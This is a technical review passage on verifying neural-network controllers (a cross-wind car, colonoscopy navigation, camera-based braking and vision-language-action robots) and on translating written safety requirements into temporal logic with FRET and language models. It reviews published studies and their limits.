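The compiler also has to be correct. The team has Agda-checked proofs for the translations to the loss function and to the verifier's queries. For the export to proof assistants, the 2026 paper gives only a short written argument, which assumes that the compiler's type checker is correct. The argument covers how the compiler treats true and false, but not the final step of writing out code for each proof assistant, where an error could easily go unnoticed. The Rocq file printed in the paper's appendix, for example, gives the conversion as x + 4/8 instead of (x + 4)/8. This may be only a typesetting error. If the real file had the same error, the induction would still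 succeed, because it works for any conversion, but the theorem would describe a car whose software adds 0.5 to each reading.

The network the verifier checks also differs from the program that runs in the car. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that converting a network to the ONNX format is still largely manual and unverified. The format also doesn't fix the order of additions, and a different order can change the result when a computer rounds after each one. They cite Jia and Rinard, who found inputs on which a network computed with rounding breaks a constraint that a verifier had proved for real numbers. The cross-wind constraint leaves no margin for such errors, since 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 is exactly 3. Checking the network against 1.2 instead of 1.25 would leave 0.05 units for rounding.

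Finally, the theorem is about a very simple car. Daggitt and colleagues call the setup a toy scenario and note that a real controller would also have to avoid obstacles and reach waypoints. The model also puts no limit on steering. If the readings jump from −3.25 to 3.25, the constraint requires the network to change the car's sideways velocity by at least 8.5 units in one step. If the units are metres and each step lasts one second, that is close to the maximum sideways acceleration that tyres can produce on a dry road, and the model assumes that the velocity changes instantly.

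## Controllers that see images: colonoscopy and camera-based braking

The car in the cross-wind received its position as an input, so converting metres to the network's units was enough to state its constraint. A camera provides no such measurement. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 1,024 brightness values, and nobody can write down the intervals of those values that mean "a car is 5 metres ahead". Engineers have either constrained a quantity that they can compute from the image and that tends to accompany danger, or added a component that reintroduces distance as a variable.

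### Sixteen brightness values from an endoscope

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) constrained the brightness of the image. The simulated robot steers an endoscope through the colon, where pushing straight into the wall can perforate it. The tip is a capsule 36 mm long and 14 mm wide that always moves forward at 3 mm per second. The controller only chooses whether to steer up, down, left or right, or go straight.

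Many earlier systems steer towards the darkest part of the image, which is usually the deepest. In a tight bend, this leads the capsule into the inner wall. The team instead used reinforcement learning to train a network to reach the end of the colon. To simplify the network's input, software divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid and averages the pixels in each square. This gives 16 numbers between 0 and 1, from x₀ in the upper left corner to x₁₅ in the lower right, few enough for a verifier to handle.

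The constraints rely on the fact that nearby tissue looks brighter. "Do not steer up when the wall above is close" becomes:

> x₀, …, x₃ in [0.8, 1] and x₄, …, x₁₅ in [0, 0.6] ⇒ action ≠ up

The other three constraints do the same for the bottom row and the left and right columns. Each one forbids one action and allows the other four.

The team trained 5,000 controllers on the hardest of four colon models. They then ran the verifier VeriNet on the best 300 from each of two training methods, standard PPO and L-PPO, the collision-limiting variant from the CROP comparison.

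| | PPO | L-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the "up" constraint | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Broke the "down" constraint | 246 | 198 |
| Broke the "left" constraint | 80 | 53 |
| Broke the "right" constraint | 167 | 161 |
| Satisfied all four | 0 | 3 |

Both methods produced controllers that reached the end of every colon model, so success rates alone would not have identified the three. If passing one constraint did not affect the chance of passing another, about ten L-PPO controllers would have satisfied all four. Perhaps many controllers are biased toward one direction, which helps with some constraints and hurts with others. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the controllers rarely encountered a bright upper edge in training, which would explain the results for "up".

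### From brightness to a perforated colon

Corsi and colleagues describe the brightness thresholds as user-defined and don't convert them into millimetres. The conversion would depend on the lamp. If brightness falls with the square of distance and a wall 10 mm away reads 0.8, the same wall reads 0.6 at about 11.5 mm, so only about 1.5 mm separates "close" from "free". With a lamp half as strong, the wall would read 0.8 at about 7 mm instead of 10 mm. The proof would still be valid for the 16 numbers, but it would cover a smaller range of distances. Wet tissue, dark fluid or a camera that adjusts its own exposure could also change the relationship between brightness and distance. Corsi and colleagues leave real robots, changing illumination and fluids to future work.

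The boxes also miss the most dangerous view, in which the capsule faces the wall squarely. The whole image is then bright, so none of the four preconditions holds. They also exclude a wall that is bright along the top and down one side, and any image containing a square with a value between 0.6 and 0.8. By volume, the "up" box contains only about 1/460 of the observations with a bright top row.

A correct action also doesn't guarantee a safe path. Going straight satisfies all four constraints, and according to the published figures the capsule turns only about one degree per second. L-PPO's limit allows an average of 500 time steps of wall contact per run, so the three controllers the study calls completely safe may still touch the wall. The checks are a reasonable way to choose among 300 controllers that all finish the task, but they are much weaker as evidence that a patient would be safe.

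### An image generator in front of the controller

A car that brakes by camera must stop before its distance to a stopped vehicle ahead reaches zero. Averaging pixels wouldn't help much here, because the brightness of a road scene depends more on the weather than on that distance.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) builds on an earlier idea by Katz and colleagues at Stanford, who replaced the camera with a trained image generator. The generator G takes the distance d and a few extra numbers z, called latent variables, and outputs a picture of the scene at that distance. The latent variables represent everything else that can change the picture, such as the weather or the look of the other car. G is trained on real images labelled with their distance, while a second network is trained to distinguish G's pictures from real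 ones.

Joining the generator to the controller N gives a single network:

> braking force = N(G(d, z), v)

The pixels are now an intermediate layer. The verifier sees six inputs, which are the distance d, the speed v and four latent variables, and each can have an ordinary interval:

- d in [30, 30.6] metres
- v in [9, 9.3] metres per second
- each latent variable in [−0.01, 0.01]

With this in place, an engineer could write any of the stopping-distance constraints for a camera-based controller. The aircraft-taxiing network in the verifier contest appears to be built the same way, since it has only four inputs even though the aircraft steers by camera. Those inputs would be the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables.

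### Ten thousand starting states

Cai and colleagues checked the closed loop, not just a one-step constraint. They divided distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. For each cell, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes which cells the car could be in after the next control step. A cell is safe if no chain of these steps starting from it leads to a collision.

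This failed for every cell when checked one step at a time, even with the car almost stationary 60 metres away. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 cm in a step of 0.05 seconds, while a cell is 60 cm wide. If the car is at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it can cross into the next cell, and the analysis then includes every position in that cell, including the edge nearest the obstacle. With enough repetitions of this rounding, a nearly stationary car can reach the obstacle in the analysis.

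The remedy is to chain two or three copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion, and round only at the end. The table shows the results with three copies.

| Controller | Decisions per second | Crashed in simulation | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |
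| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 5,707 | 776 |

Most of the crashes are probably unavoidable, because a car that braked perfectly at about 7 m/s² would crash from a similar share of the cells. (The published formula gives a deceleration of at most 0.013, so its constants are presumably on a normalised scale.) Making decisions less often makes the car perform slightly worse but makes the proof much easier, because the car moves further between roundings. An engineer who needs a proof might accept that trade.

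Although the problem has only two state variables, three-step analysis took about 374 GPU-hours for the convolutional controller and about 3,600 hours for the transformer. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with more state variables.

### What CLIPPER added

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returned to the 3,868 undecided cells with a new verifier, CLIPPER, which bounds the network and the physics together over many time steps. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can divide the set of states at a later step as well as at the start. On a standard set of 12 closed-loop problems with small controllers, it produced results for ten, more than any of the five tools it was compared with.

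On the braking problem, CLIPPER settled 1,116 of the undecided cells and left 2,752, or 27.5% of the grid. Its network analysis seems to have played almost no part in this. Most of the settled cells seem to have come from a simple argument about motion, which was applied first. The controller's output can't be negative, and drag slows the car even when the brakes are off, so a cell is safe whatever the network does if the car would coast to a stop before the obstacle. If the published counts follow the order in which the paper describes its methods, this argument settled 1,105 cells and analysis of the controller settled the other 11. The experiments took 120 GPU-hours.

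Those 1,105 proofs would hold even if the camera were covered, and they are the only ones in this experiment that don't depend on the image generator.

### What the proof assumes about the generator

All the other proofs are about generated images. Applying them to a real car requires assuming that, for every real image, the controller brakes with a force it could also have chosen for some generated image at the same distance whose latent variables lie inside their box. Neither study proves this, and Cai and colleagues say that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. For example, the proof doesn't cover fog if the generator never learned to produce foggy images.

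The latent box makes the assumption even stronger. In the generator's published design, the latent variables follow a standard normal distribution. Each one falls within 0.01 of zero about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. The verified box therefore probably contains little more than very slight variations on one typical picture for each distance. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that wider ranges would require further improvements to scalability. CLIPPER's experiment kept the limit of 0.01.

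The set-up is conservative in one respect, because it lets the latent variables take new values at every time step. The proof therefore covers images that flicker as well as images that stay the same.

An engineer can test the assumption on recorded images with a known distance. For each image, the braking force should lie within the range that the verifier computed for that distance and speed. A force outside the range shows that the generator has missed something. Passing the test on a thousand images does not prove the assumption, so the controller's safety is still uncertain because the model of the camera may be wrong.

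*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) drops the latent variables and trains a model that generates exactly one image for each state. Its training also rewards images that lead the controller to the same action as the real image, which is the property the proof depends on. Using one image per state makes the analysis easier, but that image has to represent every kind of weather and every model of car.

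### Starting from an inner layer

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to avoid generating images. It uses a network from Audi that takes images of the road and outputs the car's next waypoint. The requirement is that this waypoint never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

When every pixel could take any value, the verifier found counterexamples that looked like nothing a car would see, and experts rejected them. The verification therefore ignores the pixels and starts from a layer near the output, where the network has already condensed the image into a short list of numbers. A small classifier trained on that list expresses the condition "the road bends to the right". The verifier then searches for values of that layer for which the classifier detects a right bend and the network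 steers far left.

The inner layer also needs a box, which is a range for each neuron. Cheng and colleagues set each range from the neuron's smallest and largest values on the training images, which came from one stretch of a German motorway. These ranges alone were often too loose, so the researchers sometimes also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof doesn't apply outside the recorded ranges, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever a value leaves them.

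Under these conditions, they proved that the network meets the requirement about steering far left. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight in a right bend, and they suspect this failure is due to a weakness in the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance. A network trained to find the road tends to discard information about other vehicles before its last layers, so a precondition at those layers can't refer to them.

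The classifier has the same role here as the generator in the braking study. If it fails to recognise some right bends, the verifier skips those images. Cheng and colleagues therefore give only a probabilistic guarantee, which depends on how often the classifier misses a bend.

### Large vision-language-action controllers

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs robot movements. As of late 2026, there is no known published proof that a complete VLA satisfies an input-output constraint. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, say that existing verifiers are far from able to handle such models. Even the far smaller vision transformers in the verifier contest were often too hard for the best tool. Even with a faster verifier, somebody would still have to write a precondition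 over images and sentences.

Some recent work uses "verification" in a different sense. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the "verifier" is a second trained network that scores the actions a VLA proposes. It may well filter out bad actions, but its score is a prediction and doesn't prove that an action is safe.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does prove a guarantee about a VLA's actions when an attacker places a patch, such as a printed sticker, in the robot's view. The defence compares the model's actions on copies of the image with different areas masked out. In every run that it certifies, the robot executes only actions consistent with what the model would have done if the patch had been erased. This guarantee scales to large models because it doesn't require analysing their weights. But the action without the patch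 might itself be dangerous, so the guarantee doesn't replace a safety constraint.

The closest result to a constraint on a VLA comes from Corsi, Kim and Fox, who moved the final decision out of the large model. In their design, called FEARL, the VLA turns the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, the context. A network with two layers of 32 units receives this context together with readings from a safety sensor, and chooses the action. The constraint has the familiar form:

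> sensor readings in a given region, context anywhere in [−1, 1]ⁿ ⇒ action not in the unsafe set

The constraint applies for any value of the context, so it doesn't depend on what the VLA has perceived or misinterpreted. The indoor robot also avoids the distance problem because its safety sensor is an 11-ray lidar.

The team tested the design with SmolVLA, an existing VLA, on a simulated indoor robot. The tool ε-ProVe certified 91.2% of the small network's input space with a statistical method that aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is wrong. A shield covers the rest. The shield reduced the share of runs in which the robot broke a safety rule from 2.7% to zero. It replaced only about 1% of the actions, but the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. Corsi, Kim and Fox describe the disruption as low, which fits the number of replaced actions better than the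 number of failed tasks.

A version without camera images also ran on a physical robot, navigating by lidar and a written instruction. It had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and a collision rate of 27.8% without the shield. The result with the shield is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

FEARL can enforce only rules that can be written in terms of its safety sensor's readings. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a glass that should not stand near the edge of a table. A lidar reading can't identify a glass, so that rule would have to refer to the image again.

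## Turning written requirements into formulas: engineers, tools and language models

Most rules for household robots, like the one about the glass, start as sentences. A simpler example is "slow down near people". No verifier can check this rule until someone decides the details that the sentence leaves open. The table gives one possible set of choices for a small wheeled robot, with illustrative numbers.

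| Left open | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Does the rule cover someone behind a glass door? | everyone the person tracker reports |
| "Near" | How far away, and measured between which points? | up to 1.2 m, from the robot's body to the closest part of the person |
| "Slow" | How fast is that? | at most 0.3 m/s |
| Timing | How soon must the robot be slow, and for how long? | at once, until the person is more than 1.2 m away |
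| Exceptions | May the robot speed up to get out of someone's way? | no |
| Responsibility | Who has to react if a person walks up to the robot? | the robot only limits its own speed |
| Missing data | What if the tracker fails? | the robot stops |

With these answers, the main rule becomes:

> distance to the nearest person in [0, 1.2], all other inputs in their working ranges ⇒ commanded speed ≤ 0.3

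This formula limits the commanded speed, but the people in the room care about the actual speed. A robot that drives at 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² covers another 0.275 m before it slows to 0.3 m/s. To reach that speed by 1.2 m, it needs the lower command at about 1.5 m. Another engineer might read "slow down" as "reduce the current speed". A robot already moving at 0.1 m/s would then have to slow down further, and would eventually stop beside anyone who stayed still.

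Some answers don't fit this form. If the robot has to stay slow for two seconds after the person has left, the right command depends on earlier observations. The engineer can give the controller a timer as an extra input or write the rule in temporal logic. In temporal logic, G means "at every step from now on", F means "at this step or some later one" and X means "at the next step", so the basic rule is G(near → slow).

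### Structured English and the formula behind it

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH and translates them into temporal logic. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used it for a robot that helps people get dressed. One of their requirements reads "The robot shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop robot motion". In FRETISH it becomes:

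> Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

A FRETISH sentence has fixed slots. Here the condition is the loss of tracking, the component is the robot, the timing is "immediately" and the response is that motion has stopped. The optional slots for probability and scope are empty; scope would limit the rule to a particular operating mode. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are mandatory, so FRET accepts a requirement even if its author never considered timing.

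In FRET, "upon" refers to the moment when a condition becomes true. The formula for this requirement therefore amounts to:

> (lost → stopped) and G((not lost and X lost) → X stopped)

The part before "and" covers a robot that starts without tracking. The rest requires the robot to be stationary at any later step where tracking newly fails. Suppose tracking fails at step 2, the robot stops at step 2, and at step 3 it moves again although it still can't locate the user. This run satisfies the formula because tracking did not newly fail at step 3, though another requirement in the set may forbid the restart. With "whenever" instead of "upon", the formula would be G(lost → stopped), which forbids moving for as long as tracking is lost.

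A moving arm can't stop within a single short time step, so the translation must either define "motion_stopped" to mean that the software has sent a stop command or allow a few steps for the arm to stop. The original sentence also requires the robot to detect the loss, but in the formula, "lost" is a variable that other software sets. If that software misses the loss, the robot can keep moving without breaking the rule.

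The "whenever" version easily becomes an input-output constraint if the controller receives the tracking status as an input: when the status is "lost", the commanded speed must be zero. The "upon" version compares two consecutive steps, so it can't be checked from a single observation. Of Chakraborty and colleagues' final 117 requirements, 70.1% use "immediately" or "before". Those with "immediately" may need only a single-step check, but "before" concerns the order of events, so checking it requires a memory of earlier steps.

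### Replacing vague words with numbers

Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 English requirements from a hazard analysis. They split those that contained several obligations and merged those that meant the same thing. One sentence required the robot to "respond appropriately" when a garment wouldn't move. It became two rules, one to pause the task immediately and one to notify the user and request input before continuing.

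"Timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. A tick is one time step, so 5 ticks last half a second if the robot makes ten decisions per second and five seconds if it makes one. The numbers came from an expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments, which is a better basis than guessing but much weaker than calculating them from stopping distance.

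One requirement is that the robot detect possible collisions "with a high level of accuracy". Its FRETISH version requires that whenever a collision is possible, the robot detects it with a probability of at least 0.9. The number makes it easy to overlook a change in meaning. Accuracy normally covers false alarms too, but this formula limits only missed collisions. A detector that reported a collision at every step would satisfy it, and the robot would probably never finish putting on a sleeve.

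The whole process took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert, which is roughly four minutes per requirement. Engineers who have used FRET tend to value it for these discussions. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, reports that an industrial partner found the tool useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. It also notes that FRETISH cannot express "for every" or "there is". A rule about several people in a room therefore needs a workaround, such as using the distance to the nearest person. This works for a speed limit, but not if the robot has to treat a child and an adult differently.

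*Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes FRET's simulator and the diagrams it draws to show what a requirement means. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that engineers can also use FRET's output with model checkers or turn it into monitors that run on the robot. A mistake in the written requirement carries over into the simulation, the diagrams, the model checking and the monitors.

### How well people read formulas

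Someone has to check that the formula matches the intended meaning of the written requirement. Researchers often claim that temporal logic is easy to interpret, but they rarely test this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such a claim, and none included a test with readers other than its own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance. Participants chose among three answers: the specification is valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it wins the game for the blue team; no plan can satisfy it; or some plan satisfies it and still loses. They earned money for each correct answer.

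Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous mistake in a safety review. Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right.

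Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. The specification's format (raw formula, indented English or decision tree) made no significant difference. Working out what a set of rules still permits therefore seems harder than reading the symbols. Participants had to imagine whole plans, and the specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols. A single input-output constraint, such as a speed limit, should be easier to judge, though a list of thirty may not be.

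Earlier studies tested only people with some training. Siu and colleagues summarise one by Bollin and colleagues, in which students recognised the symbols of the specification language Z 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied learners and researchers in three written surveys and a think-aloud round. Participants made more errors when translating English into temporal logic than when reading a formula or judging whether a given run satisfied it. A reviewer who is inclined to approve a formula may not catch the mistakes made in writing it.

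### Translation by language models

Language models can write such formulas in seconds. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a model with three billion parameters on requirements from 13 fields, including robotics and medical devices. The model writes stilted English with words such as "always" and "until", which an ordinary program then converts into temporal logic. A checker tests whether the formula is satisfiable (at least one run satisfies it) and non-trivial (at least one run violates it). If the formula fails either test, a repair program tries small edits.

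About 86% of the outputs were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. About two thirds of the formulas that passed the checks were wrong by this measure. The measure is strict because a formula counts as wrong if it differs from the reference on any run, even where the English sentence supports both readings. General-purpose language models scored 15.4% or less, but the ones tested date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

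A wrong formula easily passes the checks because they don't use the original sentence. The table shows four formulas that someone might write for "slow down near people", all of them satisfiable and non-trivial. In the first three runs, the robot starts away from a person and then drives past.

| Formula | Slow only beside the person | Fast past the person, slow afterwards | Fast throughout | Slow in an empty room |
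|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(near → slow) | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| near → G slow | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| G(near → F slow) | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| G(slow → near) | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

Only the formula in the top row is correct. "Near → G slow" applies only if a person is near at the first step, so a robot that starts in an empty hall is never required to slow down, even if someone approaches later. This is an error of scope, the most common kind in Quansah and Bonnah's sample of 100 undetected errors (41%), followed by mix-ups between similar temporal operators (28%). The checks caught 28.4% of the full set of errors.

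The checks were still useful, particularly during training. When Quansah and Bonnah rewarded the model for formulas that passed, the share of equivalent formulas rose from 18.2% to 27.8%, although the reward did not depend on the sentence's meaning.

### A speed limit that never applied

*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a language model can write a sensible rule that has no effect. In 625 simulated kitchen tasks, a robot must drive past one of 18 obstacles. Six are living beings, such as a baby or a dog, six are fragile objects and six are robust ones, such as a trash bin. The robot should keep more distance and move more gently around obstacles that require more caution. A score from −1 to 1 measures how consistently it does so, and a robot that ignores the type of obstacle should score about 0.

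One of the methods tested was VoxPoser, in which a vision-language model writes a short program for each task. Bae and colleagues adapted it from robot arms to driving. The program sets a clearance radius that the route must stay outside, and a slow zone with its own radius and speed. A typical program keeps the robot 50 cm from a baby and reduces its speed to 40% within 30 cm, so a robot that keeps the required distance never enters the slow zone.

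Bae and colleagues examined the programs that Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, wrote for the original VoxPoser. The robot never slowed down because of the rule. In 65.0% of tasks, the slow zone was around the wrong object. In another 34.9%, it was around the right obstacle but smaller than the clearance radius, and in the remaining 0.2% there was no slow zone.

Even a slow zone slightly larger than the clearance radius would have failed. The software applies the lower speed when the centre of the robot enters the zone, and the centre stays about 36 cm outside the clearance boundary because the robot has a body. The slow zone therefore works only if:

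> slow-zone radius ≥ clearance radius + 36 cm

With the average clearance of 40.5 cm, the slow zone would have needed a radius of 76.5 cm. Its radius was 30 cm, which the model had copied from an example in its prompt.

The rule is an implication, "if the robot's centre is within 30 cm of the obstacle, its speed is at most 40%". An implication is true whenever its condition is false. This condition was never true, so every run satisfied the rule without the rule limiting the robot's speed. A verifier would correctly report no violation, and a shield with the same numbers would never override an action. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem either, because the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98.6% of tasks.

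The model could account for the danger. When Bae and colleagues asked it only for a clearance and a speed, without a program, its numbers followed the expected order almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98. They then tried several changes to VoxPoser.

| Version | Score of the chosen numbers | Score of the actual motion | Slow zone large enough | Arrived without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0% | 98.6% |
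| Safety advice in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0% | 98.2% |
| Numbers from a separate query | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0% | 100% |
| Clearance first, then the slow zone | 0.93 | 0.58 | 59.0% | 95.7% |

Asking for the numbers separately produced sensible values but barely changed the motion, because the model nearly always gave the slow zone the same radius as the clearance. In the version in the last row, the model gives the clearance first, and the question about the slow zone includes that value. The model then chose a large enough zone in 59.0% of tasks, and a line of code enlarged the zone to the minimum in the other 41.0%. Only that line guarantees the relationship between the two radii, and it would work with any model.

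The improvement came with 22 failed tasks, all involving living obstacles, for which the model had set the speed to about 20% of normal. The robot ran out of time in 17 of these tasks and touched the obstacle in the other five. Its distances from obstacles did not improve, and it kept the requested clearance in only 56% of the tasks that Bae and colleagues compared. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, putting safety advice in the prompt gave a higher motion score than the three-step version but led to far more failed tasks. These experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may not recur with other seeds.

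Giving the English sentence directly to a robot worked no better. Bae and colleagues tested this with a vision-language-action model called π0.5-OpenTau. When the instruction named the obstacle and told the robot to slow down and keep its distance, the robot arrived without a collision in 34.7% of tasks, compared with 38.7% when the instruction gave only the destination.

### Rules written by a regulator

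*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a regulator write safety rules in English, have them translated into signal temporal logic and check them on recorded runs, without access to the controller. Each run gets a number for each rule, called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The size of the number measures the margin. Even an empty rule can get a high robustness value.

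For the rule about people, the standard definition gives, at each moment:

> robustness = the larger of (distance − 1.2) and (0.3 − speed)

A run's score is the lowest value reached during the run. A robot that correctly slows to 0.25 m/s half a metre from a person scores 0.05, while one that moves fast with nobody within 5 metres scores at least 3.8. If a regulator adds up the scores of many runs, as one of ROVER's measures does, a few runs without people can outweigh several violations.

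Sakano and colleagues also use the worst run and the average of the violating runs, which avoids this problem. They let the regulator give each rule a weight, so that avoiding a collision counts for more than avoiding wear on the motors. But robustness depends on the units, so stating a distance rule in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its influence on the weighted total by 100.

In tests on a racing game and a mobile robot, the developers retrained their controllers in response to the scores. The rate at which runs satisfied the rules rose by an average of 43.8% across six rules, but the worst violations became less severe for only three of them. A retrained TurtleBot 3 also drove more smoothly in the real world. These results show that feedback from written rules can improve a controller, but they cover only the situations in the recorded runs. Sakano and colleagues leave the choice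 of those situations to others.

### Language models with human review

One reason to use language models is that too few people can write formulas. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) describe translation by experts as a bottleneck and propose a tool called REACT. In REACT, a language model lists several structured-English readings of a requirement instead of choosing one. A program then finds a run that one reading allows and another forbids, and the engineer accepts or rejects that run. After a few such answers, one reading is left, and FRET turns it into a formula.

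This suits the evidence on human readers fairly well, because the engineer judges one concrete run at a time instead of having to imagine everything a formula permits. For the four formulas about slowing down, the run "fast past the person, slow afterwards" rules out two of the wrong ones, and "slow in an empty room" rules out a third. However, REACT can only choose among the readings the model has listed. It is also a proposal, and Mavridou and colleagues report no experiment on whether engineers end up with the right formula.

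Most input-output constraints are short and contain no nested temporal operators, so NeuroNL2LTL's 28% probably understates how well a model could formalise them. In *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) conclude that current tools are more reliable with short assertions about one point in a program than with complete specifications. They also cite Req2Spec, a language-processing tool that correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements from Bosch.

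The argument against relying on models is that each safeguard is poor at catching the errors models make. Consistency checks miss most wrong formulas, and reviewers tend to approve what they read. If a requirement doesn't state a number, models can't work it out from the text. In the dressing study, the expert spent ten hours deciding what vague phrases meant. A model might shorten the ten weeks of writing and cross-checking, but if it also fills in the numbers, nobody may notice that a decision was needed. This is how the 30 cm got into the VoxPoser programs.

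*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, similarly argues that models may draft specifications but should not have the authority to approve them. It calls for other checks to cover syntax, types, satisfiability, the link to the original requirement and agreement with the system's observed behaviour. This seems right, but every number should also have a named source other than the model.

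Checking a set of rules is harder than checking one rule. Suppose the robot must also arrive within 60 seconds when someone calls it from 20 metres away. Both rules can hold if the building is empty, so the set is satisfiable. But a person who walks beside the robot all the way keeps it at 0.3 m/s, and it covers only 18 metres in the time allowed. To find this conflict, a tool has to check realisability, which means checking whether some robot could obey all the rules whatever the people around it do. FRET can do this. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient consistency checking for signal temporal logic as an open problem.

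### Checks that catch a wrong formula

An engineer can detect an empty precondition by using the solver to search for an observation that satisfies the precondition alone, without the postcondition. If none exists, the constraint is worthless. The search should be limited to values the sensor can report, since a box with sensible-looking bounds may still lie below the smallest possible reading.

That would not have exposed the problem with the VoxPoser rule, because positions within 30 cm of a baby do exist, but the planner kept the robot out of them. To catch this, the engineer has to count how often the condition was true in simulation or on recorded runs. If the count is zero, the rule may still be useful, since a rule for emergencies may rarely apply, but someone should then construct a run in which it does. The engineer can also test the rule by changing it. For example, if raising the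 speed in the slow zone from 40% to 100% changes none of the runs, the rule has no effect.

A verifier can be used to test a constraint in the same way, with two controllers that each take a minute to write. One that always drives at full speed must fail the constraint, and one that always stands still must pass. If the fast controller passes, the input box is empty or the postcondition is wrong.

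Examples on both sides of each bound catch a different set of mistakes. The person who knows the task writes down the expected result before anyone evaluates the formula:

| Distance to the person (m) | Commanded speed (m/s) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 0.29 | allowed |
| 1.19 | 0.31 | violation |
| 1.20 | 0.31 | violation |
| 1.21 | 0.80 | allowed |

These four rows expose a reversed inequality, a limit in the wrong units, or a "less than" where the engineer meant "at most". For a controller that scores separate actions, one example should rank the forbidden action second, because the two readings of "do not select" give different results in that case. For rules about time, the examples have to be short runs and should include bad ones. All four formulas in the earlier table allow the run in which the robot behaves well, so that run alone can't distinguish them. Examples can't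 show that 1.2 m is the right distance, which has to be calculated or measured.

Translating the formula back into English lets people who can't read formulas check it, and NeuroNL2LTL can generate such explanations. The person or model translating should see the formula and the meaning of its variables but not the original sentence, because otherwise the translation may just repeat it. Since plain English didn't help the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, the translation should also state what the formula permits. Almost everyone would accept "The robot must slow down within 1.2 metres of a person", but a parent is much more likely to object when told that the same rule lets the robot drive past a toddler at full speed from 1.3 metres away.
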